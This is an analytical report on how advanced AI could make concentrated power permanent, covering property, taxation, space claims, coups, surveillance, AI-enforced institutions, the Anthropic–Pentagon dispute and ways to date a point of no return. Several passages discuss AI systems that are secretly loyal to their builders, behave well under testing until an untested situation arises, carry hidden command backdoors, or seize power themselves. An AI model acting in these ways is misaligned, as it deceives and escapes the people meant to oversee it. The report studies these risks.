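Critics who expect the most from AI think Trammell and Patel assume too much about the law. Zvi lists several unstated premises, including that humans will remain the main owners of capital and that property claims will hold however large they get. He quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares holding a legal title against a superintelligence to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card in crayon and waving it at the sea.

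Humans might not keep their property even if everyone obeys the law. If AI systems are allowed to own capital and invest better than people, they are the faster-growing group in the formula above, and Zvi expects them to end up with nearly everything. If the law forbids them to own anything, he thinks it becomes difficult for them to trade at all.

The critics have some historical support. Russian landowners in 1917 and Chinese landlords in 1950 held titles that courts had recognised, but they lost their land once the people with guns stopped enforcing those titles. Ownership on its own is therefore unlikely to be permanent, because it lasts only as long as someone is willing and able to defend it.

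But the power to tax might disappear first. Trammell and Patel describe an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries. If one raises its tax, the investor can put all new investment in the other. That country will then have twice as much capital as the first in around a decade if capital earns 5 per cent a year, or in one year if it earns 100 per cent. The low-tax country could soon outgrow the rest of the world and become too strong for anyone to punish. A government that waited to see how unequal things became might by then be unable to reduce the inequality.

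### Claims to space

Trammell and Patel mention outer space as one place where owners might put capital beyond the reach of taxes. If distant star systems are as easy to defend as MacAskill thinks they might be, claims to them could be permanent.

The result would then depend heavily on how people first divided up the star systems. If whoever reached a system first could keep it, the most powerful group when settlement began would keep nearly all resources. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. Owners might later trade or give away some systems, but nobody could force them to. MacAskill estimates that sending small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy, and to other galaxies, would take only as much energy as the Sun produces in minutes or hours. He therefore thinks settlement could begin surprisingly soon after AI speeds up technological progress.

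In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) want governments to start work now on legal rules for property beyond Earth. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 already forbids countries to claim territory there. Property rules would be most useful if made before settlement, while the settlers still depend on Earth. If space settlements were easy to defend, no court could later enforce a tax or a confiscation against an owner who refused to comply.

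Ownership may not be so easy to make permanent. MacAskill notes that castles and trenches each favoured defenders until attackers found ways to overcome them. His argument depends on defenders keeping their advantage even after people have invented everything they can, and nobody knows whether they would. Even an owner whom no outsider could conquer might lose a star system to his own heirs or guards.

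### Which kind entrenches the others?

Of the ruler, the values and the ownership of resources, the ruler can change the other two fastest. A government that controls the police can seize a company in a day and rewrite the school curriculum within a year. While a ruler stays in office, his opponents usually cannot use a tax to redistribute property or an amendment to change entrenched values, because a legislature must pass both.

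Concentrated property entrenches a ruler more slowly and less reliably. Taiwan's Kuomintang lost the presidency in 2000 despite its business empire. It kept much of its property afterwards, and Taiwan did not pass a law to recover the party's improperly acquired assets until 2016, when the party's opponents first won a majority in parliament. In Russia, Khodorkovsky had a fortune but no control over the police, and he lost both the fortune and his freedom. Property would entrench a ruler much more securely if it included the army, as it might if the ruler owned the machines that did the fighting.

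Fixed values would be the hardest to undo, because they could remove the wish to use any remedy. Citizens designed to approve of a ruler will not vote him out, and soldiers designed to protect an owner will not let anyone tax him. MacAskill's emphasis on values therefore seems right, but it rests entirely on argument, because in every historical case in this report some people still wanted change and could pass that wish on to their children.

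Values become fixed when somebody decides what the new minds will want, and a ruler or a very rich owner is in the best position to do so. It therefore seems sensible to concentrate on keeping rulers removable while people still choose their own values, because elections no longer help once a ruler has designed most of the voters. If rulers can be removed, a later government can revisit taxes, property claims and the rules for designing minds.

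## What would advanced AI do to each way of removing rulers?

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list four things that have made governments unstable: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technology that favours new values, and rebellion from within. They argue that AI able to do every job could remove all four. Their list is not meant to be complete and leaves out elections.

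Most of this is projection, because nobody has built AI that can do every job. So far AI has helped human soldiers, police officers and officials with parts of their work.

### Soldiers and officials who refuse

A ruler needs many people to carry out orders, and those people can refuse or change sides. This route to removing a ruler matters more than any other, because coups account for about two-thirds of the dictators' falls that Svolik counted, and mass protests are much more likely to succeed when soldiers defect.

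In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could end a ruler's dependence on other people. If machines could do the work of soldiers and civil servants and obeyed only the leader, he could seize power without winning anyone over. He could also later replace anyone who had helped him. They think this could happen in an established democracy.

They expect courts, legislators and the public to insist that government AI follow the law. But a system trained to obey both the law and the head of state might carry out an illegal order if it has no clear rule about which comes first. They also worry that AI could be secretly loyal to someone else, such as the head of the company that built it, and that a few people might keep the most capable systems to themselves. All of this requires AI far more capable than what existed when they wrote, though they note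 that many researchers think it could plausibly arrive within five or ten years.

### How much governments have automated

As far as is publicly known, no government had replaced its army, police or civil service with AI by late 2026. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six systems that governments have used for narrower jobs.

| System | Country | What it does or did | What people do or did |
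| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flock Safety | United States | Reads number plates in over 6,000 cities | Search the records and stop cars |
| Live facial recognition vans | Britain | Look for suspects among passers-by | Decide whom to stop |
| SlimmeCheck | Netherlands | Flagged possible welfare fraud in Amsterdam | Investigated the claims |
| Lavender | Israel | Recommended people in Gaza as military targets | Approved the targets |
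| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | China | Combines data on residents of Xinjiang | Question and detain people |
| Sfera | Russia | Recognises faces in the Moscow metro | Make arrests |

Sania and her colleagues found features that help repression in both democracies and autocracies, such as merged databases and safeguards that users could ignore. Moscow introduced Sfera as a way to pay fares, but by 2022 police had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests. Amsterdam, by contrast, scrapped SlimmeCheck after audits found bias. We can't infer from this comparison how often AI strengthens rulers, because it covers only six systems and leaves the features that might limit repression for later research.

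Lavender suggests that refusal can become less likely even while people keep their jobs, because they may have little time to object. The Israeli military says analysts checked that each target met the legal criteria. But according to investigative reports that Sania and colleagues cite, analysts spent about 20 seconds on each target, checking only that the target was male, although the system was wrong about 10 per cent of the time.

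In 2024, the American military began using Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, in connection with its operations, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic has allowed it to use Claude for weapons development, foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, among other things (RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026)). These are mostly tasks for analysts and engineers. Even in Ukraine, where drones do much of the killing, both armies still need hundreds of thousands of soldiers.

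### Protests and strikes

The best evidence that AI already affects a way of removing rulers comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines whether protests lead local police to buy facial recognition, and whether the technology then reduces protest. It combines news records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020 with 28,023 contracts between public security agencies and facial-recognition firms.

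When unrest in a prefecture, the level of government below a province, rose by one standard deviation, purchases of facial-recognition AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it. Using only unrest that local weather helps to predict reduces the risk that some other local change, such as rapid growth, caused both the unrest and the purchases, and it raises the estimate to between 0.35 and 0.38.

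Weather that usually increases unrest did so less where the police had already built up more AI. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, did not have this effect, which suggests that police use was responsible. Agencies that had bought more AI also later hired fewer police, leaving fewer officers who might refuse an order.

Repression also seems to have helped China's AI industry. Within two years of getting a first police contract that followed unrest, firms were producing about 49 per cent more software, and they became about three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues call the result an "AI-tocracy", in which the regime and its AI firms strengthen each other, but they do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

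Few local protests threaten the Communist Party, and the study can't show whether facial recognition would stop a nationwide movement. But national movements often begin as local ones. If police identify the first fifty protesters and visit them at home, the protest may never grow into a campaign that researchers would count.

Strikes put pressure on a ruler who needs what the strikers produce. In late 1978, striking oil workers shut down most of Iran's production, which helped bring down the Shah. Davidson and colleagues expect that AI workers could make strikes ineffective. They cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, which might fall below $1 with mass production. But today's robots can't do most of the jobs in a refinery or a port, so strikes can still put pressure on rulers nearly everywhere.

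### Armed rebellion

Rebels need recruits, weapons and somewhere to hide. *AGI and Lock-in* considers an extreme way to deny them all three, in which a separate AI system watches each person constantly. In 2022, renting roughly as much computing power as a human brain uses cost about $10 an hour, or $87,600 a year for each person watched, which was more than American income per head. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 each decade. After ten years at those rates, watching one person for a year would cost between about $290 and $14,600.

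These figures leave out cameras and assume AI that understands what it sees as well as a person does. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that a dominant government would need to go that far, since stopping anyone from acquiring serious weapons might be enough.

The war in Gaza is a reason not to overestimate current AI systems. Israel had the AI targeting system Lavender, control of the air and far more soldiers than Hamas, but Hamas was still fighting two years after the war began.

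### Elections

Voters can remove a ruler if they can learn about the alternatives, officials count the votes honestly and the loser leaves. AI might make it harder for voters to learn about the alternatives, through propaganda and surveillance, but there is little evidence that it has yet saved a ruler who would otherwise have lost. Before Hungary's 2026 election, politicians from the governing party posted AI-generated videos of their opponent, Péter Magyar, but he still won overwhelmingly.

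AI could do more damage by giving a leader who loses an election a reason to stay. In the earlier example, the defeated leader expected to gain 36 from waiting for the next election and 30 from fighting, so he left. Suppose machines that obey only him raise his chance of winning a fight from 0.6 to 0.9 and reduce his losses from fighting from 30 to 10. Fighting is then worth 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80, which is more than the 36 he expects from waiting, so he stays.

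Machines that obey only the certified winner would have the opposite effect. If they cut the election loser's chance of winning a fight to 0.05 and the harm from fighting stays at 30, the expected value of fighting is minus 25. Elections might then be safer than they are today.

### Immortal and copied rulers

Medicine might one day stop ageing. If it doesn't, a ruler could try to have his brain copied into a computer, or have an AI trained to decide as he would. *AGI and Lock-in* treats brain copying as plausible soon after AI matches human abilities, but the technology is a long way off today. In 2024 scientists published a complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, but such a map is not a working copy of the brain. The fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons, while a human brain has about 86 billion.

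Copies of a ruler might also come into conflict. Finnveden and colleagues point out that people's goals are partly about themselves, so each copy would care about its own happiness. Two copies of a dictator might each want to be in charge. A specially designed AI could be easier to keep loyal to a single goal.

A software copy of a dead ruler would also need people to obey it, and human generals might see no reason to do so. A ruler would therefore gain much more from copying himself if machines already enforced his rule.

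### Foreign rivals

Foreign removal requires another state strong enough to act. Davidson and colleagues argue that very rapid AI progress might give one country extreme dominance over the rest, in which case a successful coup there could decide who controls the world. *AGI and Lock-in* instead considers a world government, which most major powers might set up by agreement.

No country has such a lead today. AI may already have helped a foreign state remove a ruler, though. According to RedState, Anthropic raised concerns about Claude's use in a sensitive overseas operation, which media reports identify as the American capture of Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. It is unclear what Claude contributed, and American forces might well have captured him without it.

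### How an AI-run institution could last

Past regimes changed partly because successors reinterpreted what the founders wanted. A written constitution records little of what they thought. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing an institution's goals in an AI system, or in a copied human mind, which could be asked about cases the founders never imagined.

Computers can preserve such a record almost perfectly. Suppose each stored digit has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong. Taking the majority value across three copies reduces the chance of an error to about three in a million, and using five copies reduces it to about one in 100 million. Keeping copies in many places would also protect the institution from local disasters, since only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

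But AI systems that govern have to learn, and learning might change their values. The institution could guard against this by starting an unchanged copy of the original system whenever it faced an important decision. Someone would have to tell the copy what had happened since it was made, and could mislead it. Finnveden and his co-authors therefore suggest starting several copies, briefing each one differently and letting them discuss the case.

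A majority vote among copies of an AI system can correct random changes, but it doesn't help if the same argument persuades them all. The institution could respond by keeping its systems away from that argument. In the extreme case, it could halt philosophy and new technology.

The enforcers would be AI systems as well. The institution could test them in simulated crises, often reset them to a state it had already checked, and have other systems supervise them. Some situations are too complicated to simulate, and a disloyal system might behave well until it met one. Tools for reading the enforcers' internal workings might expose disloyalty that the tests missed.

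Finnveden and colleagues think the arguments about preserving information and preventing disruption are solid, but they are less sure that AI systems can be given the right goals and will keep them. Storing data reliably is ordinary engineering, whereas nobody has tested whether an AI system stays loyal for a century. Their main uncertainty about attacks is cybersecurity, because a single hack might affect every copy of a system at once.

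Their argument also starts with an institution that already dominates the world militarily and economically, so it is much better at explaining how a victorious ruler could stay in power than how anyone would reach that position.

The same methods could protect a democracy. AI enforcers could prevent coups and make defeated leaders leave, while voters still chose the government. But an AI-enforced constitution would remove disobedience as a last resort. If the constitution contained a serious mistake and the amendment procedure didn't work, no officer could remedy the mistake by refusing an order.

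### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026 the American government and the AI company Anthropic fought over who decides how the military may use AI. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, but it refused to let the military use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded permission for "all lawful use" (National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*).

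Anthropic did not give in, and on 3 March Secretary of War Pete Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk. The department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in their work for it.

Two courts then reached different results under different laws. On 27 August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that one designation was illegal retaliation for the company's public statements, as Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* reports. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the record behind the government's actions "slim". On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. The court held that training Claude to refuse certain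 tasks counts as manipulating how the product works, even if the company's motives are good.

The case was still open in November. Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear it (Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the government had urged the court to refuse (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely, because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

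The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, wrote that control of the military belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company" (quoted by MeriTalk). The democratic argument for the government's position is that voters can dismiss a president but not a company's executives.

However, Anthropic was refusing to supply its AI for certain uses, which is different from commanding the army. Seventeen former national security officials warned the court that the ruling would discourage AI companies from building in safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. A promise to use AI only lawfully is also a weaker check if the government decides what is lawful.

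The dispute showed that a supplier can refuse a government and survive, at least in a country with independent courts, and that a government can drop one supplier and look for another. A company's refusal is therefore a bit like an officer's resignation, which stops a ruler only if enough others also refuse.

### Reasons to doubt that AI will protect rulers

Oppositions can use new technology too. Beraja and colleagues cite several studies showing that social media and better communications helped protest movements and populist parties. The Syrian rebels who overthrew Assad in 2024 used drones they had built. Whether AI follows this pattern probably depends on who has access to it. If a government has a thousand times as much computing power as its opponents and can cut off their access, equal skill won't help them much. Davidson and his co-authors therefore want AI companies to share their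 most capable systems with several independent groups.

Rulers also depend on foreign suppliers. Most of the world's advanced AI chips come from factories in Taiwan, which need machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. This gives other countries some power over a ruler who relies on AI, but they can't use it quickly, because chips keep working for years after delivery. A more immediate weakness may be the ruler's dependence on the people who repair power stations and data centres. A few thousand skilled workers could shut these down by striking, as Iran's oil workers did in 1978. A ruler would still need these workers even if he paid them well and watched them closely, which would be easier with such a small group.

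A ruler might also lose control of his own AI. At a hearing in the Anthropic case in May 2026, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). A dictator who replaces his generals with machines no longer risks a military coup, but he has to trust the engineers who trained the machines. They might have kept a hidden way to take command, which they could use to overthrow him.

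That could remove the ruler without helping anyone else, since the engineers might rule in his place. Davidson and colleagues also describe coups that succeed only until the AI systems seize power for themselves.

Popper's point about information still applies. People who fear a ruler hide what they think, so an AI system trained on their public statements will learn a false picture of their views. Facial recognition can identify a protester but not show how many people who stayed home agree with him. An AI adviser would have no career to protect, so it might tell a ruler things his ministers won't. But better information may matter less to a ruler with a machine army that can't defect. Many dictators fell after a mistake turned the army against them, and this ruler could survive the same mistake.

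### Which routes would close first

Small protests would probably stop working first, because police can already identify the people who start them. This is most likely in rich, well-organised dictatorships such as China's. Officials' refusal to follow orders would probably weaken next, since AI can take over desk work before it can take over physical work. Strikes, armed rebellion and soldiers' refusal to follow orders depend on physical work, so they should last longer. Elections could keep working as long as a defeated leader needs human help to stay in power.

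Svolik's count gives a rough idea of how much each change would matter. The table divides the roughly 4,600 years of dictatorship in Geddes and colleagues' data by the number of falls that would remain if AI eliminated some ways of removing rulers and left the others unchanged.

| Routes still open | Falls in the record | Average time between falls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 303 | 15 years |
| All except coups | 98 | 47 years |
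| Only assassination and foreign intervention | 36 | 128 years |
| Only foreign intervention | 16 | About 290 years |

The count leaves out natural deaths and constitutional exits. The routes also affect one another. Plotters who could no longer stage a coup might ask a foreign government for help. But invasions often succeed because the defending soldiers give up, and a machine army might not.

For every route to close, several things would have to be true at once:

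- AI could do all the work of the army, the police and the administration, and could keep itself supplied with power and chips.
- The ruler could be sure that the systems obeyed him and not the people who built them.
- They would stay loyal as they learned and as newer systems replaced them.
- The ruler would never die, or would have a successor whom the systems accepted.
- No foreign state or alliance could defeat him.

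None of these was true of any ruler in late 2026. The first would make the others easier to achieve, because a government with millions of capable AI workers could use them to check loyalty, extend the ruler's life and build weapons. But rival governments could do the same, so a ruler might be safe from his own people long before he was safe from other states.

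## Where does the point of no return lie?

No ruler in late 2026 met the conditions for permanent power, but people who wait until one does will probably be too late to prevent it. The AI forecaster Kokotajlo (2020), in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, made a similar argument about the danger that AI systems will take control of the world. He thinks the date to worry about is the day when people trying to reduce that danger can no longer reduce it significantly. This point of no return, as he calls it, might come years before any AI system governs anyone.

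Kokotajlo gives three examples of how it could become too late to prevent a takeover before the takeover happens. A developer might have a superhuman AI system that it still keeps contained, while nobody knows how to make such systems safe and competitors are about to release their own. Weaker AI systems might earn so much money that opposition to slowing their development becomes too strong to overcome. Or AI persuasion tools might have made politics so tribal that no government listens to warnings.

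This matters to anyone making long-term plans, since ten years of training would be wasted if the chance to use it ended in five. But "significantly" leaves open how much ability people must lose. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo describes the loss of "most of our ability" and expects it to happen gradually. A gradual loss has no natural date, so someone has to choose the threshold that counts as the point of no return.

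MacAskill applies the idea to human rulers in his essay for Forethought. He thinks the point of no return might come well before anyone has the technology to make power permanent, because a government that is secure for a few years could use that time to develop it. He also suggests that the American founders may have shaped the very distant future. If the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds its liberal values into institutions that AI enforces, those values could last indefinitely. The founding would then be an early cause of a permanent outcome, but the last chance to prevent that outcome would come later, since Americans have had many opportunities since 1787 to abandon the founders' values.

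### What a claim of permanence has to explain

Stead and Hobbs look for an order that "cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed", but they don't specify how difficult or unlikely reversal must be, or over what period. Two people could therefore apply their test to the same ruler and place the point of no return decades apart. *Here Are The Pathways*, an overview of lock-in, defines lock-in as stability for centuries, millennia or longer, but doesn't specify a probability.

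*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that anyone who claims a loss is permanent must explain why the realistic ways of recovering would stay closed. Showing that nobody had recovered by some date is not enough, and neither is a low estimated chance of recovery. For a dictatorship, the explanation has to cover why elections, coups, uprisings, invasion and the dictator's death would each fail to bring recovery.

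Stead and Hobbs provide part of such an explanation, because most of the mechanisms they list would close a particular route. For example, loyal AI systems would close the route of a coup if they replaced the officials who might otherwise stage one. They add that a society might become dependent on its AI systems, which would make the ruler harder to remove, though not necessarily impossible. These are good reasons to think that the routes could close, but a claim that a particular ruler had passed the point of no return would also need evidence that the routes had closed.

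In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) proposes a threshold for a decline that happens without a dictator. In this scenario, governments hand more and more decisions to AI because human deliberation is slow, and officials gradually lose the expertise to take those decisions back. Sahoo argues that recovery becomes infeasible once expertise falls below a critical level. In Sahoo's simulations, reaching that point takes 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with standard safeguards.

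Those figures come from a model, not from observing real institutions decline. The argument for infeasibility is also mainly about cost. Sahoo accepts that an institution could in theory rebuild its expertise, but thinks it would have no incentive to pay for it. Elections continue in the scenario, so voters might demand that institutions pay, although Sahoo expects the systems to be too opaque by then for anyone to challenge them. The threshold therefore seems to mark the point where recovery would cost more than institutions would normally pay, though people might still recover control by spending more.

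### A definition with a cost, a period and a probability

Climate scientists have found a way to date a point of no return. In *The point of no return for climate action*, Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues (2018) estimated the latest year in which governments could start acting and still have a 67 per cent chance of keeping warming below 2°C in 2100. That year was 2035 if the share of renewable energy rose by 2 per cent a year, and 2045 if it rose by 5 per cent a year. For a 95 per cent chance at the slower rate, governments had to start by 2022.

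These estimates are old, but the method is useful because each date applies to a particular goal, means and probability, so the dates do not contradict one another. EGU's *The point of no return* describes the method's outer limit as the case where the world stops all emissions instantly. If even that would miss the goal, no slower policy could meet it.

The same approach can work for concentrated power. The following definition is a new synthesis, which none of these writers has proposed:

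- Power is still reversible at cost c over time T if the routes of removal that cost no more than c have a combined chance of at least p of succeeding within T.
- The point of no return is the last moment at which this holds.

Anyone who uses the definition must also specify whose power they mean and who would remove it. The chance of success has to include the chance that anyone tries. Almost any past dictator would have fallen that day if every soldier and official had stopped obeying him at once, but that tells us little about how likely he was to fall.

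Each grade of reversibility has its own point of no return. The point for ordinary politics comes when the combined chance of reversal through elections, parliaments and courts falls below p. A ruler may still fall to a mass protest or a bloodless coup after that, so the point for all peaceful routes may come later. The last point comes when the chance falls below p even with war included. Adding routes can't lower the combined chance, so for the same p and T a ruler never passes the point for force before the point for ordinary politics. In Nicaragua, the point for ordinary politics probably lies between 2008, when the authorities began disabling opposition parties, and 2016, when the main opposition lost its seats, while the point for force may not have come.

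Suppose a dictator faces three independent threats. In any decade, a coup and an uprising each have a 10 per cent chance of removing him, and a foreign invasion has a 5 per cent chance. His chance of staying in power for a decade is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 77 per cent, so the chance that he is removed is about 23 per cent over ten years and 73 per cent over fifty. If the threshold p is 50 per cent, his power is irreversible over ten years but reversible over fifty.

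The answer also depends on cost. The table assumes that a coup would kill 100 people, an uprising 5,000 and an invasion 200,000.

| Most deaths people would accept | Routes that count | Chance of removal in 10 years | Chance of removal in 50 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | Coup | 10% | 41% |
| 10,000 | Coup, uprising | 19% | 65% |
| No limit | Coup, uprising, invasion | 23% | 73% |

Two people can agree on every fact about this dictator and still disagree about whether the point of no return has passed. With p at 50 per cent and fifty years to wait, someone who would accept 10,000 deaths still considers him removable, but someone who would accept only 500 does not.

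Real threats are rarely independent. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that safeguards which look separate can fail together if they rely on the same institutions or communications. Similarly, coups, uprisings and invasions all depend partly on whether the army will fight for the ruler. Suppose there is an even chance that his army is completely loyal, in which case nothing can remove him. Otherwise the chance of removal is 46 per cent a decade. The overall chance of removal in the first decade is still 23 per cent, but over fifty years it is only 48 per cent instead of 73. With p at 50 per cent, the point of no return has already passed.

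### Why the point can come before the technology

The same example shows that the point of no return could come long before a ruler has the means to stay in power. Suppose everyone knows that on a certain date the dictator will have a machine army that can defeat any coup or uprising, leaving invasion as the only threat. After that date, the chance of removing him within fifty years is 23 per cent.

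With p at 50 per cent, however, the point of no return comes about 21 years before the machines are ready. All three routes are then open for the first 21 of the next fifty years and only invasion is possible for the remaining 29, so the chance of removal is almost exactly 50 per cent. A year later the chance is slightly lower, although the dictator is no stronger than before.

This supports Kokotajlo and MacAskill's argument, but the figure of 21 years depends on people behaving as usual until the deadline. The dictator's opponents might try harder as it approached, and he might become more careful. If no machines were coming and the risks stayed the same, the chance of removal over the next fifty years would always be 73 per cent, and the point of no return would never arrive.

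### Lock-in escape velocity

MacAskill gives another reason why the point of no return might come early, which he calls lock-in escape velocity. Suppose the leaders of a world government are very likely to stay in power for ten years, and during that time they find ways to make another twenty years very likely, then another forty, and so on. They can keep power indefinitely if they secure each term before the previous one ends, even without a plan for ruling forever.

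He thinks leaders would have strong reasons to stay in power. Whatever they value, holding power helps them protect it, and if technology lets them live indefinitely, they have more to gain from staying. They might also introduce surveillance for a good reason, such as preventing terrorists from making biological weapons, and later use it to protect themselves.

Whether the leaders can rule forever depends on how likely "very likely" is, and MacAskill does not put a number on it. In the table, the first term lasts ten years, with a 10 per cent risk of losing power, and each later term is twice as long as the one before. In one version, the risk stays at 10 per cent in every term. In another, it falls slowly, to a half, a third and then a quarter of its original level. In the last, it halves each term.

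| Terms completed | Years in power | Risk stays at 10% | Risk falls slowly (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%…) | Risk halves (10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%…) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 310 | 59% | 79% | 82% |
| 10 | About 10,200 | 35% | 74% | 81% |
| 20 | About 10.5 million | 12% | 69% | 81% |
| Endless | Forever | 0% | 0% | 81% |

If each term carries the same risk of losing power, the leaders will therefore eventually lose it, however long the terms become. They have a chance of ruling forever only if the risks of all future terms add up to a finite total. If the risk starts at 10 per cent and halves each term, the total is 20 per cent. If it instead falls to a half, a third and then a quarter of its starting level, and so on, the total grows without limit, and the chance that they stay in power shrinks towards zero, though extremely slowly.

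Even the version with a constant risk per term requires the yearly risk to fall from about 1 per cent in the first term to about 1 in 49,000 in the tenth, because the tenth term lasts 5,120 years and its total risk must stay at 10 per cent. Some dangers might not shrink at all. A fixed yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, perhaps from a hidden flaw in the AI systems that protect the leaders, would add only about 1 percentage point to the risk of the first term, but it would give the leaders a 99 per cent chance of losing power during the tenth.

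But rulers who fall short of escape velocity could still do terrible harm. A 35 per cent chance of lasting ten thousand years is far from permanence, yet no past regime has lasted anywhere near that long. We also have no evidence that any ruler's risk has kept halving for several terms.

Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* describes a benign version of the same process. The country leading in AI might pause development for one month, use that month to decide whether it needs another, and keep extending the pause. Or a global convention might adopt a temporary constitution for a year while delegates negotiate a better one. Short commitments are easier to agree on than a decades-long pause, and people can decide on each extension using what they know by then.

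A reader's comment on *Bootstrapping to viatopia* objects that constitutions lasting longer and longer would also be a gradual slide into lock-in. The reader adds that rulers who entrench themselves want the same thing throughout, whereas people who pause to reflect may change their minds. Whether each extension needs fresh consent seems important. Ordinary politics can still reverse a pause that ends unless people renew it. If the officials running the pause can extend it themselves, it could gradually become locked in.

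### Objections to any threshold

One objection is that nobody can measure these chances in advance. In November 2023, hardly anyone would have given Syria's rebels an even chance of overthrowing Assad within thirteen months, but they succeeded. Assad's fall also shows that a route can reopen, so to say that the point of no return has passed is to forecast that the route will stay closed.

In *AGI and Lock-in*, also for Forethought, Finnveden and colleagues suggest expressing this uncertainty by distinguishing how stable an institution is from how sure we are of its stability, so that someone can call an institution "50% likely to be very stable". Suppose we think a dictatorship is equally likely to be fragile, with a 40 per cent chance of falling in a decade, or closed, with a 1 per cent chance. The average is about 20 per cent. If p is 10 per cent, the regime is still reversible by that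 average, but there is an even chance that it has already passed the point of no return. It seems better to report both possibilities than only the average.

Past rates of coups and uprisings give us a starting point for estimating how reversible a familiar dictatorship is. No such rates exist for a ruler with a machine army, so any number would be a judgement. The definition cannot fix that, but it can show which route to reversal two people disagree about, and that is easier to investigate than whether a ruler is "irreversible".

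Choosing p is also a value judgement, as is choosing how many deaths to accept. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) show why a yes-or-no test of permanence does not work. They imagine a totalitarian regime that controls the Earth and leaves humanity only a slight chance of escaping. Calling this a permanent loss would look strange if people later escaped, but saying nothing permanent had happened would miss how bad it was.

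Cotton-Barratt and Ord propose measuring how much of the future's expected value an event destroys. Suppose a free future is worth 100, a future under the regime is worth nothing, and the chance of escape is 5 per cent. The takeover reduces the expected value from 100 to 5, and if the last chance of escape later disappears, it falls to zero. They count both events as existential catastrophes. In the same way, a ruler can pass one point of no return with p at 50 per cent and another with p at 1 per cent, and both dates are worth knowing. Researchers can give dates for several thresholds, as the climate scientists did, and let readers choose.

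The point of no return also depends on who is acting. On 4 August 2024, a single student in Dhaka could do almost nothing to remove Sheikh Hasina, but the army's commanders could end her rule by refusing to shoot at the crowds, as they did the next day. Kokotajlo's definition refers to what "we AI risk reducers" can do, so the date might be different for another group. This is not a serious problem as long as people say whom they mean. To judge how secure a ruler is, it makes sense to consider what everyone except the ruler could do. A group deciding what to do should consider only what it and its likely allies could achieve.

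The most troubling objection is that declaring the point passed may discourage resistance that would have worked. Suppose the 10 per cent chance of a successful uprising in the earlier example comes from a 40 per cent chance that one starts and a 25 per cent chance that it then succeeds. If experts persuade people that resistance is hopeless, the chance that an uprising starts might drop to 8 per cent, which reduces the chance of a successful one to 2 per cent. For someone who would accept 10,000 deaths, the chance of removing the dictator within fifty years then falls from 65 to 47 per cent. If p is 50 per cent, the declaration would have been false before it was made and true afterwards. Dictators know that discouraging resistance helps them stay in power, so they have strong reason to look invincible.

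Declaring that all is lost may lead people to give up. Researchers can reduce this danger by publishing each route's estimated chance of success, with their reasons, since even a small chance may be worth taking when millions of people would benefit. Saying nothing is also risky, because people who think they have plenty of time may let the easier, peaceful routes close. Warnings that time is running out can also do harm, because someone who believes this is the last chance to remove a ruler may start a coup or a war that turns out to be unnecessary.
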